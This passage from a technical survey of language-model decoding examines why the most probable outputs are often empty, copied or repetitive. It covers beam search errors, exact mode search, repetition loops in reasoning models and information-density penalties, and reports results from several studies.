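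| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | Writing the last sentence of a story | 1,571 stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering requests | 1,000 prompts | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Answering requests | 1,000 prompts | 16% |
| Guanaco | Answering requests | 1,000 prompts | 7.7% |

As source sentences grew longer, the translation model gave the empty output a lower probability, but the empty output was more often the most probable one. This fits the argument about distractors, because the probability of any individual translation fell much faster. For the three larger models, the probability of an empty output stayed about the same or fell as the reference answers got longer, but the empty output was again more often the most probable one.

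Whether a prompt was open-ended also mattered. Most prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, while those that led Alpaca and Guanaco to an empty mode were generally open-ended. Some non-empty modes were also useless. LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's were often a piece of it, and Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts. Further training on full responses made empty modes much rarer but did not remove distractors. Yoshida and colleagues could not run the search on the largest public models of the time, and all five models they tested generated English text.

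### Modes of a fixed length

Many researchers think the most probable text is inherently bad. Aboulalaâ, for example, describes it as flat, repetitive and prone to loops, and so not worth finding. If that were the whole explanation, removing the empty output would only leave another bad output as the most probable. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a given length. The table shows some results for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand.

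| Required length | Log-probability | Most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 tokens | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 tokens | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 tokens | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The empty output is about five times as probable as the 12-token translation, which is good. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent and relevant once the length allowed a full sentence. They published a random sample of 30 such outputs from the story model and judged all of them grammatical and relevant to the story.

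The published translations include errors. For the reference "Leave your parents to me", the 10-token mode is "Leave it to me to trust my parents." Another mode is a shorter sentence with hash signs around it to make up the required 12 tokens. BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, rose from 27.7 for the unrestricted modes to 47.9 at 12 tokens. BLEU reached only 5.8, partly because the references were up to 20 tokens long.

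The search stopped at 12 tokens because longer outputs required too much computation. Long outputs have low probabilities, so the search must extend each partial output further before ruling it out. Realistic translations often have 30 tokens or more. The experiment therefore shows that short texts have good modes less probable than the empty one, but it does not show what the modes of a paragraph look like.

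### Attribute-conditional search

Fixing the output length is one example of what Yoshida and colleagues call attribute-conditional search. The user picks a property that good outputs have, such as being complete or not repeating the prompt, and looks for the most probable output among those with that property. The restriction doesn't change how the model ranks these outputs. In the previous section's opening example, requiring a non-empty output is enough to put the correct translation ahead of the empty one.

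An exact search is too expensive for most properties, so Yoshida and colleagues adapted beam search. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token, given that the finished output will have property a, is

P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, a) = P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) × P(a | y₁, …, yᵢ) / P(a | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

When the logarithms of these terms are added over all positions, each numerator P(a | …) cancels the next denominator. Only the last one remains, along with a constant that is the same for every candidate:

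score = log P(y₁, …, y_t) + log P(a | y₁, …, y_t)

The first term is the ordinary beam search score. The second is a small classifier's estimate of the chance that this partial output will end up with the property. The classifier is trained on samples from the model. Its estimate enters the total only once, so its errors do not build up from token to token.

The translation experiment set the output length in advance and compared this method with a beam search forced to end at exactly that length. At width 5 and the length of the reference, the classifier led to the more probable output for 62.5% of sentences, against 26.4% for the simple method. BLEURT rose from 59.9 to 63.9, and BLEU was about the same (17.3 against 17.4). The simple method often cut sentences off in the middle. Neither method is ready for practical use, because the length of the reference is not available in a real system.

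Yoshida and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA-7B without any instruction training. Here the property was a high score from a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. On 248 short prompts, three human raters preferred the new outputs 55.0% of the time and ordinary beam search's outputs 30.5%. Avoiding empty outputs did not account for all of this preference. When ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the reward model still scored the new output higher in 59.9% of cases and lower in 19%. However, a reward model measures general quality, so this experiment does more than remove distractors. Yoshida and colleagues present it as only suggestive.

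### Copy noise in translation data

Developers of translation systems often add text from the web to their training data, and some of the translations in it are copies of the source. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, counted a target sentence as a copy if it shared at least half of its words with the source. By this measure, copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of two standard training sets, English–German and English–French. The researchers found the problem when they plotted the probability of sampled translations against their BLEU scores. For one source sentence, a cluster of samples had very high probability but almost no overlap with the reference, and these samples were copies of the source.

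Ott and colleagues measured the probability of each token in a copy. The first token had a low probability, which matched the rate of copies in the training data, but after about three tokens, each further token was almost certain. If 1% of the training examples are copies, a copy therefore has a probability of roughly 1% whatever its length. A 20-token translation in which each token has a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about 0.08%, so the copy is about twelve times as probable.

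As with the empty output, a narrow beam usually drops the copy at the first token, and a wider beam is more likely to keep it. In English–French translation, copies rose from 2.6% of outputs with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam width of 20.

Ott and colleagues tested whether copies caused the loss of quality at large beam widths. They trained models on 270,000 English–German sentence pairs that contained no copies, then replaced a chosen share of the translations with copies of the source and trained again. With 1% copies, BLEU at width 20 was 3.3 points lower than with none. With 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every width except 1 (greedy decoding).

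Two remedies each greatly reduced the drop in BLEU at large beam widths. One removes suspicious sentence pairs before training, and the other discards finished outputs that share at least half of their words with the source. Together they raised BLEU by 0.5 points over the original system. For the models trained only on clean data, BLEU rose as the beam got wider.

### Data noise or model failure

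Yoshida and colleagues show that noise in the data is enough to make the most probable output a bad one, but not that noise is the cause in any particular model. The evidence for noise as the cause differs between copies and empty outputs.

There is strong evidence that noise in the training data causes copying, because adding copies to the data created the problem and removing them reduced it. Model error can make copying worse. Ott and colleagues found that pairs of human translations of the same English–French sentence had an average BLEU of 44.5, while pairs of model samples had only 28.6. The model therefore spread its probability over more varied translations than people write. Each good translation then gets less probability than it should, so a distractor needs less noise to overtake it. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes a related fault in language models,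 whose uncertainty per token is about right at the start of a text but grows too large as errors accumulate.

The same tendency can also weaken a distractor. When copies were rare in the training data, the model's samples contained fewer exact copies than the data did. Partial copies, which were not in the data, accounted for the difference.

Empty outputs are harder to attribute to the training data. *Making the Most of your Model* reports that 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings often used to train translation systems, have an empty English side. At that rate, the empty output is the most probable one for any sentence with more than about 256 equally likely translations, a number that eight choices between two wordings would produce. But developers can easily filter out such pairs, and Shi and colleagues still found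 empty translations after doing so.

The story model is a clearer case of model error. Its training stories were much cleaner than translation data, but it gave the empty output an average probability of four or five in 10,000. Yoshida and colleagues accept that this is model error and suspect that further training on the stories did not fully replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

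Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, looked for the stage at which the most probable sequences, or modes, stop matching those of the true distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution of real text, so they built an artificial language with seven tokens and at most ten tokens per sequence. A computer can list all of its roughly 12 million possible sequences. They drew training data from a known distribution over these sequences, trained a small neural network on the data, and decoded from the network.

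The mode recovery cost, measured at each stage, is how far down a distribution's ranking one must go to find all of the k most probable sequences of an earlier distribution. With k = 200, if one of the true distribution's 200 most probable sequences ranks 50,000th in the trained model, the cost is at least 50,000.

The result depended on the kind of language. In one version, a neural network generated the true distribution, so sequences followed regular patterns. In another, every sequence had its own random probability. A third version combined the two, and Kulikov and colleagues consider its mix of patterns and exceptions closest to real data. With 100,000 training sequences, the mixed language had the highest cost in the training data, even before any model was trained.

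Training made this worse for the mixed language, even for small values of k. For the random language, the trained model did about as well as the data. For the regular language, the model sometimes did better than the data, because it was the same type of network as the one that generated the language. Beam search with a width of 500 also missed more of the trained model's most probable sequences for the mixed language than for the other two, whether the model was trained on 500,000 sequences or 5 million.

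## Why high-probability text repeats itself

A decoder that searches for probable text often repeats the same phrase until it reaches a length limit. Each copy of a phrase raises the model's probability for another copy. Repeating a phrase can therefore start out less probable than writing new text but become more probable within a few sentences.

Suppose every sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each token of a new sentence a probability of 0.5. If the output repeats its last sentence instead, each token has a probability of 0.4 in the first repeat, 0.7 in the second, 0.9 in the third and 0.99 in every later one.

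| Sentences added | Token probability in the latest repeat | Probability of the repeats | Probability of one new text | Repeats ÷ new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,100 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1,000,000 |

More predictable new text only delays the crossover. Even if each token of new text has a probability of 0.9, each new sentence multiplies the probability of the output by 0.35, while each further repeat multiplies it by 0.90. Ancestral sampling would rarely enter this loop, because the first repeat has a probability of about one in 10,000 and the remaining probability is spread over a huge number of new sentences. The loop is a low-entropy distractor, in the previous section's terms.

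Greedy decoding cannot leave the loop, because the repeated token has a probability of 0.99 at every step. Beam search can keep a partial output that leaves the loop, but leaving multiplies that output's probability by 0.01 or less, and each new token then multiplies it by 0.5, so it soon drops out of the beam. A sampler has a 1% chance of leaving at each token, so it stays for about 100 tokens on average.

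### Token probabilities in human and decoded text

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) brought wide attention to these loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the first 1 to 40 tokens of web documents not seen in training, and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row.

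| Text | Perplexity | Share ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Ancestral sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |

The human text's perplexity of 12.38 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 8%, and the beam search text's 1.48 to about 68%. Human text mixes probable tokens with surprising ones, so the probability rarely stays high for several tokens in a row, whereas in beam search text it stays high almost throughout. Sampled text avoided loops but was less probable than human text and often incoherent.

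Holtzman and colleagues considered whether the repetition came from search error, with beam search missing better texts that were also more probable. They rejected this explanation because human text is much less probable per token than beam search text. That comparison shows that people do not write the most probable text, but it does not rule out some other good text that is more probable than the repetitive one. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so a decoder that makes every word as predictable as possible will not write as people do. If so, larger models with the same training objective would probably not solve the problem.

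Repeating a phrase by hand raised its probability each time for the vast majority of phrases tested, including randomly chosen ones.

### How repetition reinforces itself

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed the model a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books, and a generator of random token sequences.

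When the sentence appeared a second time, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average token probability kept rising with each copy until it reached a ceiling. It rose faster for sentences that were more probable at the start, and came close to the ceiling after only a few repeats. Greedy decoding and beam search are designed to produce such high-probability sentences, so their output is especially prone to looping.

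Copying from earlier text often gives the correct next word, since names and set phrases recur throughout a document. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns copying as a shortcut and applies it to whole sentences, which people almost never repeat back to back (0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia data).

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, place more emphasis on the training data as a cause. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and loops in the output, and loops became much rarer when they stopped the model from attending to repeated words during training. They argue that other training remedies work for the same reason, because they all penalise repetition in the data.

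A little repetition in the data is enough to produce the feedback even in a perfect model. Suppose that one document in 1,000 repeats a sentence forever, and that in all the others each sentence has a 1% chance of being repeated immediately. A perfect model then assigns a first repeat a probability of about 1.1%. After one repeat, the chance that the document is a looping one has risen to 9%, so the probability of another repeat is 10%. The probability of another repeat rises to 91% after two repeats and 99.9% after three.

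Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a small model to find paths through a graph. When one training example in 1,000 went back and forth between two points forever, the model's probability of turning back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant.

A loop is easiest to prevent at its start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) located the first repeat in degenerate outputs from pruned language models (models made smaller by removing parameters). A minimal change at that point could often disrupt the loop.

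Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the feedback with further training. They built artificial texts that repeat one sentence and trained the model to halve a token's probability with each copy. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, against 1.1% in human text, and perplexity improved slightly. Switching the original model from greedy decoding to top-p sampling, which a later section describes, had a larger effect, lowering the share to 1.4%.

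### Decoding that never ends

A loop can also keep the output from ever ending. Aboulalaâ calls a model "tight" if generation is certain to stop eventually. Suppose a model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.01 at every position and some other token 0.5. This model is tight, because ancestral sampling stops after 100 tokens on average and produces an infinite output with probability zero. Greedy decoding never picks the end-of-sequence token, so its output never ends.

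Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that any decoder that leaves out at least one token at each step can produce endless output. These decoders include greedy decoding, beam search and the common forms of truncated sampling. The proof constructs a tight model whose end token always ranks last, so it does not show that endless output is common.

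They therefore tested two kinds of small trained recurrent network, which continued sentences from Wikipedia up to a limit of 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With the simpler network, 12.35% of greedy outputs reached the limit, against 1.38% at beam width 2, 0.25% at width 4, and none with ancestral sampling. A wider beam helps here because it keeps more candidates at each step, so the end token is more likely to be among them.

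After further training on Wikipedia, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 left 37.91% of greedy outputs unfinished at 500 tokens. That limit is much shorter than 1,500 tokens, so some might have ended later. Welleck and colleagues then changed the model so that the probability of the end token rises at every step. All outputs finished, but perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

### When outputs loop and when they stop early

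Length bias and looping both come from preferring high probability, though one makes outputs too short and the other makes them too long. Suppose that an output has entered a loop in which the repeated token always has a probability of 0.99 and the end token has the other 0.01. Greedy decoding picks the more probable token at each step, so it never stops. But the most probable finished output is the one that stops at once, because every finished output includes the factor of 0.01 for the end token, and each further repetition multiplies its probability by 0.99.

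In this example, a beam of width 2 keeps both the loop and the output that stopped, which has probability 0.01. The loop is more probable for 458 tokens. One token later its probability falls below 0.01, and the search returns the short output. With a limit of 200 tokens, the loop would still be more probable when the search ended. In a real model, the end token shares the remaining 1% with thousands of other tokens, so a narrow beam is likely to drop the short output and a wide one to keep it.

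Holtzman and colleagues' results fit this account. Prompted with a news story about unicorns, GPT-2 Large looped at beam width 32 and stopped immediately after the prompt at widths of 64 or more. Across all their prompts, the average output became shorter as the beam widened, which largely explains why wider beams looked less repetitive. The number of distinct three-word sequences stayed very low at every width.

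Length normalisation can make looping worse, because dividing by length removes the advantage of stopping early but not that of repeating. In the example at the start of this section, the average log-probability of the repeated tokens approaches −0.01, against −0.69 for new text. A minimum length has a similar effect. Yoshida and colleagues' fluent modes of a fixed length had at most 12 tokens, which may be too short for repetition to be more probable than fluent text.

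Repetition also depends on the task. In translation, the source sentence limits what the output can say, so loops are less of a problem, and the usual problem with a wide beam is that outputs are too short. Stories and other open-ended texts leave more room for loops, especially with greedy decoding or a narrow beam.

### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became a serious problem again in reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

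Pipis and colleagues found that every model they tested looped under greedy decoding, and that smaller models in a family looped more. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for one with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so they conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

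They describe two ways such errors cause loops. In the first, the right next step is hard to identify. Suppose that in the training data, the right step comes next 70% of the time and a return to an earlier point 30% of the time. A student model that cannot tell which of five steps is right gives each a probability of 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding goes back every time.

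Repetition can come from small but persistent errors in a model's probabilities. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on searches that chose among five paths at random. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2 but tended to favour the same path each time it returned to the choice. Greedy decoding kept taking that path and found the goal in 44% of cases, while sampling found it in about 99%. Changing the training data to favour untried paths raised greedy decoding's success rate to 100%.

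Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They ran open models at a moderate temperature with a mild penalty on repeated tokens, and commercial models at their default settings. The table gives the share of responses that looped.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
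|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (thinking mode) | 0% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking mode) | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking mode) | 0% | 4.7% |

Duan and colleagues find no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop. In their tests, looping falls with size among the DeepSeek models, as Pipis and colleagues also found, but not among the Qwen3 models.

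When a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. Loops of whole statements often started earlier, with sentences that repeated the same content in different words. A detector that checked the model's internal states for this repetition caught 64% to 76% of such loops before the text itself began to repeat, typically more than 1,000 tokens ahead, but it also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses.

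### Advice on temperature

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches 0. If a repeated token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01, a sampler stays in the loop for about 100 tokens on average at temperature 1, but for about 2,100 at temperature 0.6.

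Pipis and colleagues report that most developers of reasoning models advise a temperature high enough to avoid loops, citing the public pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives the usual range as 0.6 to 1, based on documents from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI.

A higher temperature does not correct errors in what the model has learned. In Pipis and colleagues' graph task, a model that could not identify the right path took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Duan and colleagues still found loops of digits at temperature 1 and note that raising the temperature often makes reasoning less accurate.

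### How far newer models have reduced the problem

Loops are now rare when strong models answer ordinary questions at their default settings. Duan and colleagues found no loops on AIME 2025 in eleven of the twelve commercial configurations they tested. Part of this improvement comes from sampling, so it does not show that greedy decoding avoids loops. When Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding, several instruction-tuned models looped little, but reasoning models from the same families looped often. Wang and colleagues still describe beam search as prone to repetition.

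Other recent measurements vary widely between models. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models no topic and found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs overall, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared models from 2024 and 2026 and found loops in about 12% to 14% of Mistral's responses on health misinformation in both years.

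The measured rate of repetition also depends heavily on how repetition is defined. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) examined a 27-billion-parameter model converted to read and write single bytes. Some sequence of eight tokens recurred in 46% of its answers, but only 4% to 6% contained loops or repeated whole sentences. Further training of an earlier version of the model cut the share of samples with faults, including repetition and stuttering, from 11.9% to 0.2%. One form of this training lowered the model's accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems from 97.7% to 80.7%, and an additional training stage raised it only to 92.7%.

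## What beam search fails to find

A narrow beam usually discards empty and copied translations at an early step, even when they are the model's most probable outputs. It can discard good outputs in the same way.

### Pruning without an estimate of what follows

At each step, beam search ranks partial outputs by the probability of the tokens they already contain and makes no estimate of how probable their continuations are. Suppose a translation can begin in three main ways:

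| Beginning | Probability | Best completion | Best whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| "There" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| "Rain" | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |

A beam of width 2 drops "Rain" at the first step, so the search can no longer find the mode, which begins with that word.

A* search, a standard method for finding the best path to a goal, ranks each partial path by its score so far plus an estimate of what the rest will add. This estimate, called a heuristic, is admissible if it never makes the rest of a path look worse than it is. Eikema and Aziz describe beam search as a search with a non-admissible heuristic, because it can underestimate how probable a completion will be. Beam search ranks partial outputs only by their probability so far, which is equivalent to treating every completion as certain. That would be admissible if the search kept every partial output.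 But dropping "Rain" amounts to assuming that none of its completions can be more probable than the best completion of "It" or "There".

Beam search also never compares partial outputs of different lengths, which Stahlberg and Byrne consider one of the main sources of search errors. Suppose a five-token beginning with a log-probability of −6 just misses a place in the beam. Twenty-five tokens later, the log-probabilities of the outputs still in the beam may have fallen to −14, but the search never goes back to extend the discarded beginning. A finished output can compete with longer ones only if it ranked high enough to stay in the beam at the step where it ended. Kasai and colleagues note that the "first come, first served" rule in popular libraries discards all unfinished outputs once k have finished, even if one of them would have ended with a higher probability.

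As in the first section's modified example, a wider beam can lose an output that a narrower one finds. *Beam Search* (2022) describes a version that prevents this. At each step it fills the places in the beam in order, and the candidates for each place extend only the partial outputs that held that place or an earlier one at the previous step, so adding a place at the end cannot push out anything the narrower beam kept. The search also continues until no partial output in the beam could beat the best finished one. It can still miss the mode, but widening the beam never makes the result less probable.

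Pruning is even less reliable when a program has to estimate the probabilities. He and colleagues analyse a search that draws N samples after each partial output and uses each token's frequency as its probability. In a huge vocabulary, many of the samples are rare tokens that turn up once. Each gets an estimate of 1/N, far above its true probability, and together they can push the right answer out of the beam. He and colleagues construct a case where the right token has a probability of 2% at every step, and the search loses the right answer at least half the time with up to 156 samples per partial output. This is a worst case, since the proof needs a vocabulary of far more than six million tokens. Ignoring tokens that turn up too rarely greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

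### An exact search for the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne find the mode with a depth-first search, which follows one partial output to its end before trying the next:

1. Run ordinary beam search and use the log-probability of its output as the bound.
2. Extend partial outputs one token at a time, trying the end-of-sequence token first.
3. Abandon a partial output as soon as its log-probability falls below the bound.
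4. Whenever a finished output beats the bound, raise the bound to its log-probability.

When no partial outputs are left to extend, the best output found is the mode. The pruning is safe because a partial output can only become less probable as it grows, which is also why their stopping rule for beam search is safe. The exact search compares a partial output with a finished one, whose probability cannot change, while beam search compares it with other partial outputs that may themselves become much less probable.

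The method is practical because the probabilities of all partial outputs of a given length add up to at most 1. If the bound is a log-probability of −10, or about one in 22,000, at most about 22,000 partial outputs of each length can exceed it. The search tries the end-of-sequence token first because the empty output often gives a bound of about this size.

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, counted how many times exact search had to run the model. About half of their translation sentences needed no more than 1,000 runs, but some needed 100,000 or more. Yoshida and colleagues reduced the memory that exact search needs, which let them find the most probable outputs of three models with 7 billion parameters: LLaMA-7B, Alpaca and Guanaco. Exact search relies on the fact that adding a token never raises an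 output's probability, and the same fact can speed up ordinary beam search. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020) extends the highest-scoring partial output first and stops at the first finished output it reaches.

### Search errors that hide empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne ran the exact search on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set, using a standard Transformer translation model.

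| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to references | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Beam search with width 100 took ten times as long as with width 10 and still made search errors on 53.6% of sentences. Its BLEU score was lower because the translations were too short.

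About nine-tenths of beam search's errors at width 10 were on sentences whose mode was an empty translation. These made up 51.8% of all sentences, and beam search missed the mode on every one because it never returned an empty output. Beam search is fairly good at finding the mode when it isn't empty. It missed about 12% of these modes, while greedy decoding missed about 45%.

A stronger model, a larger Transformer, had fewer errors of both kinds. Beam search with width 10 missed its mode for 32.1% of sentences, and the mode was empty for 25.8%. For an older recurrent network, the figures were 58.4% and 47.7%. For the main model, the mode was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

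Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that translation models of this kind need "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they consider a serious fault in the models. The empty outputs are model errors, although Yoshida and colleagues' argument about distractors implies that even a perfectly trained model could have such modes. With large language models, too, a more probable output is not necessarily better. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) found that changing the decoding method to get more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy.

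### Exact search at a chosen length

Ruling out empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence and ran the exact search again, the search mostly replaced the empty translations with very short ones. Many outputs were between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length.

Excluding short outputs lowers the bound and makes the search much slower. Stahlberg and Byrne dropped any sentence whose search took more than a day on one processor, which left 73.0% of the test set for this experiment and 48.3% for the experiments below. Beam search with width 10 scored 37.0 on the remaining sentences and 30.3 on the full set, so the remaining sentences were easier to translate.

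| Decoder | BLEU | Length relative to references |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact search at the length of the width-10 output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search at the reference length | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam search, width 10, with length normalisation | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact search with length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |

When the exact search had to match the length of the beam search output, the two got the same BLEU score. On these sentences, the search errors therefore helped only by keeping translations at a sensible length. A real system can't get the gain at the reference length, because it has no reference translation.

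Length normalisation makes the usual pruning rule unsafe, because adding a token can raise an output's average log-probability. Stahlberg and Byrne therefore use a separate bound for each length. If the beam search output averages −0.6 per token, a 10-token output needs a total log-probability above −6 to beat it, and a 25-token output needs one above −15. (Their formula adds 1 to each length to avoid dividing by zero.) The search can abandon a partial output only when its log-probability is below the bound for every length it could still reach.

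Exact search with length normalisation scored 36.4, below the 37.0 of plain beam search, and Stahlberg and Byrne infer that length normalisation does not repair the model. But their table shows that normalisation also lowered the score of beam search, to 36.3. The loss therefore comes from normalisation, which favours translations that are slightly too long, rather than from exact search. Once normalisation removed the preference for short outputs, a more thorough search did not make translations worse.

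### Tasks with few correct answers

Beam search misses the most probable output much less often when an input has only one or two good outputs. Stahlberg and colleagues compared translation with grammatical error correction, using the same architecture for both. They measured ambiguity as the average number of edits needed to turn one human answer into another, divided by the average answer length. Translation was much more ambiguous. Even at a width of 500, beam search missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences in each of four translation directions. For grammar correction, it found the most probable output for every sentence at any width above 10, and wider beams did not reduce quality.

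The same pattern held within each task, but weakly. Sentences whose human answers differed more had more search errors under greedy decoding, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.24.

*Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studies a task with almost no ambiguity. A model receives a word and a grammatical description, such as German *Bruder* in the genitive plural, and writes the inflected form, *Brüder*. Across 90 languages, greedy decoding with a Transformer missed the mode, the most probable output, less than 1% of the time, and the mode was never empty. The average log-probability was −0.62 for the most probable form and −6.56 for the empty output. For a German–English translation model in the same study, greedy decoding missed the mode on 63.1% of sentences, and beam search with width 100 missed it on 44.3%.

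Forster and colleagues take this as evidence that neural models are not inherently unsuited to generating language. They do not settle whether ambiguity or a lack of training data causes the problem in translation. A second type of model, trained on only 56 examples of the West African language Zarma, gave the empty string the highest probability for 81% of test words, even though the task is just as unambiguous in Zarma.

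### Evenly spread information

In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (2020), Meister, Vieira and Cotterell suggest that, besides avoiding short outputs, the pruning that causes beam search's errors favours text whose information is evenly spread, which people also prefer.

The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in cognitive science, speakers who can express a message in several ways tend to choose the one that spreads its surprisal most evenly. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the word "that" is optional. Without it, "you" both marks the start of a new clause and begins its content. Including "that" spreads this information over two words.

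An exact search may return an output with one very surprising token if that token avoids the combined surprisal of many later ones. The empty output is the extreme case, since all its surprisal comes from one end-of-sequence token. Beam search tends to drop such an output at the surprising token, before competing outputs have accumulated more surprisal.

Meister and colleagues make this precise by adding a penalty to the search for the mode:

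score(y) = log P(y | x) − λ × R(y), where R(y) = Σₜ (uₜ − min uₜ)²

Here uₜ is the surprisal of the token chosen at position t, min uₜ is the surprisal of the most probable token at that position, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. With λ = 0, the best output is the mode. Meister and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the best output becomes the one greedy decoding produces. A similar penalty on sets of k outputs gives beam search with width k.

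In the worked example from the first section, BC has a log-probability of −1.02 and a penalty of 0.05, because B is slightly less probable than A. Each output beginning with A has a log-probability of −2.30 and no penalty. BC scores highest until λ reaches about 26, after which the greedy output does. A much smaller λ is enough to rule out an empty output. If the end-of-sequence token has a probability of one in a million and the most probable first token has 0.5, the empty output's penalty is 172, and a λ of 0.001 puts the correct 20-token translation from the section on length ahead of it.

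Meister and colleagues tested the idea on German–English and English–French translation. With a strong enough penalty, exact search scored close to the best beam search, and BLEU rose as the surprisals within each sentence became more even. They also tried the penalties within beam search on 1,000 English–French sentences. Ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500. At width 500, beam search scored between 36.0 and 36.4 with their penalties and 35.1 with length normalisation.

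These results show that discouraging very improbable tokens removes much of the harm of a thorough search, but they are weaker evidence that evenness itself matters. The penalty R measures the distance from the most probable token, so an output that always takes that token has no penalty, even if its probabilities alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. Meister and colleagues also tested two direct measures of evenness, the variance of the surprisals and the differences between neighbouring ones. These performed worst of all the penalties, perhaps because they do not penalize a sentence for being surprising throughout. The variance formula also gives an empty output no penalty, because its single surprisal has no variance.

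The link between evenness and BLEU may also partly reflect length. As the penalty weakens, exact search returns more empty outputs. These have very uneven surprisal, according to Meister and colleagues, and they score badly because they contain no translation.

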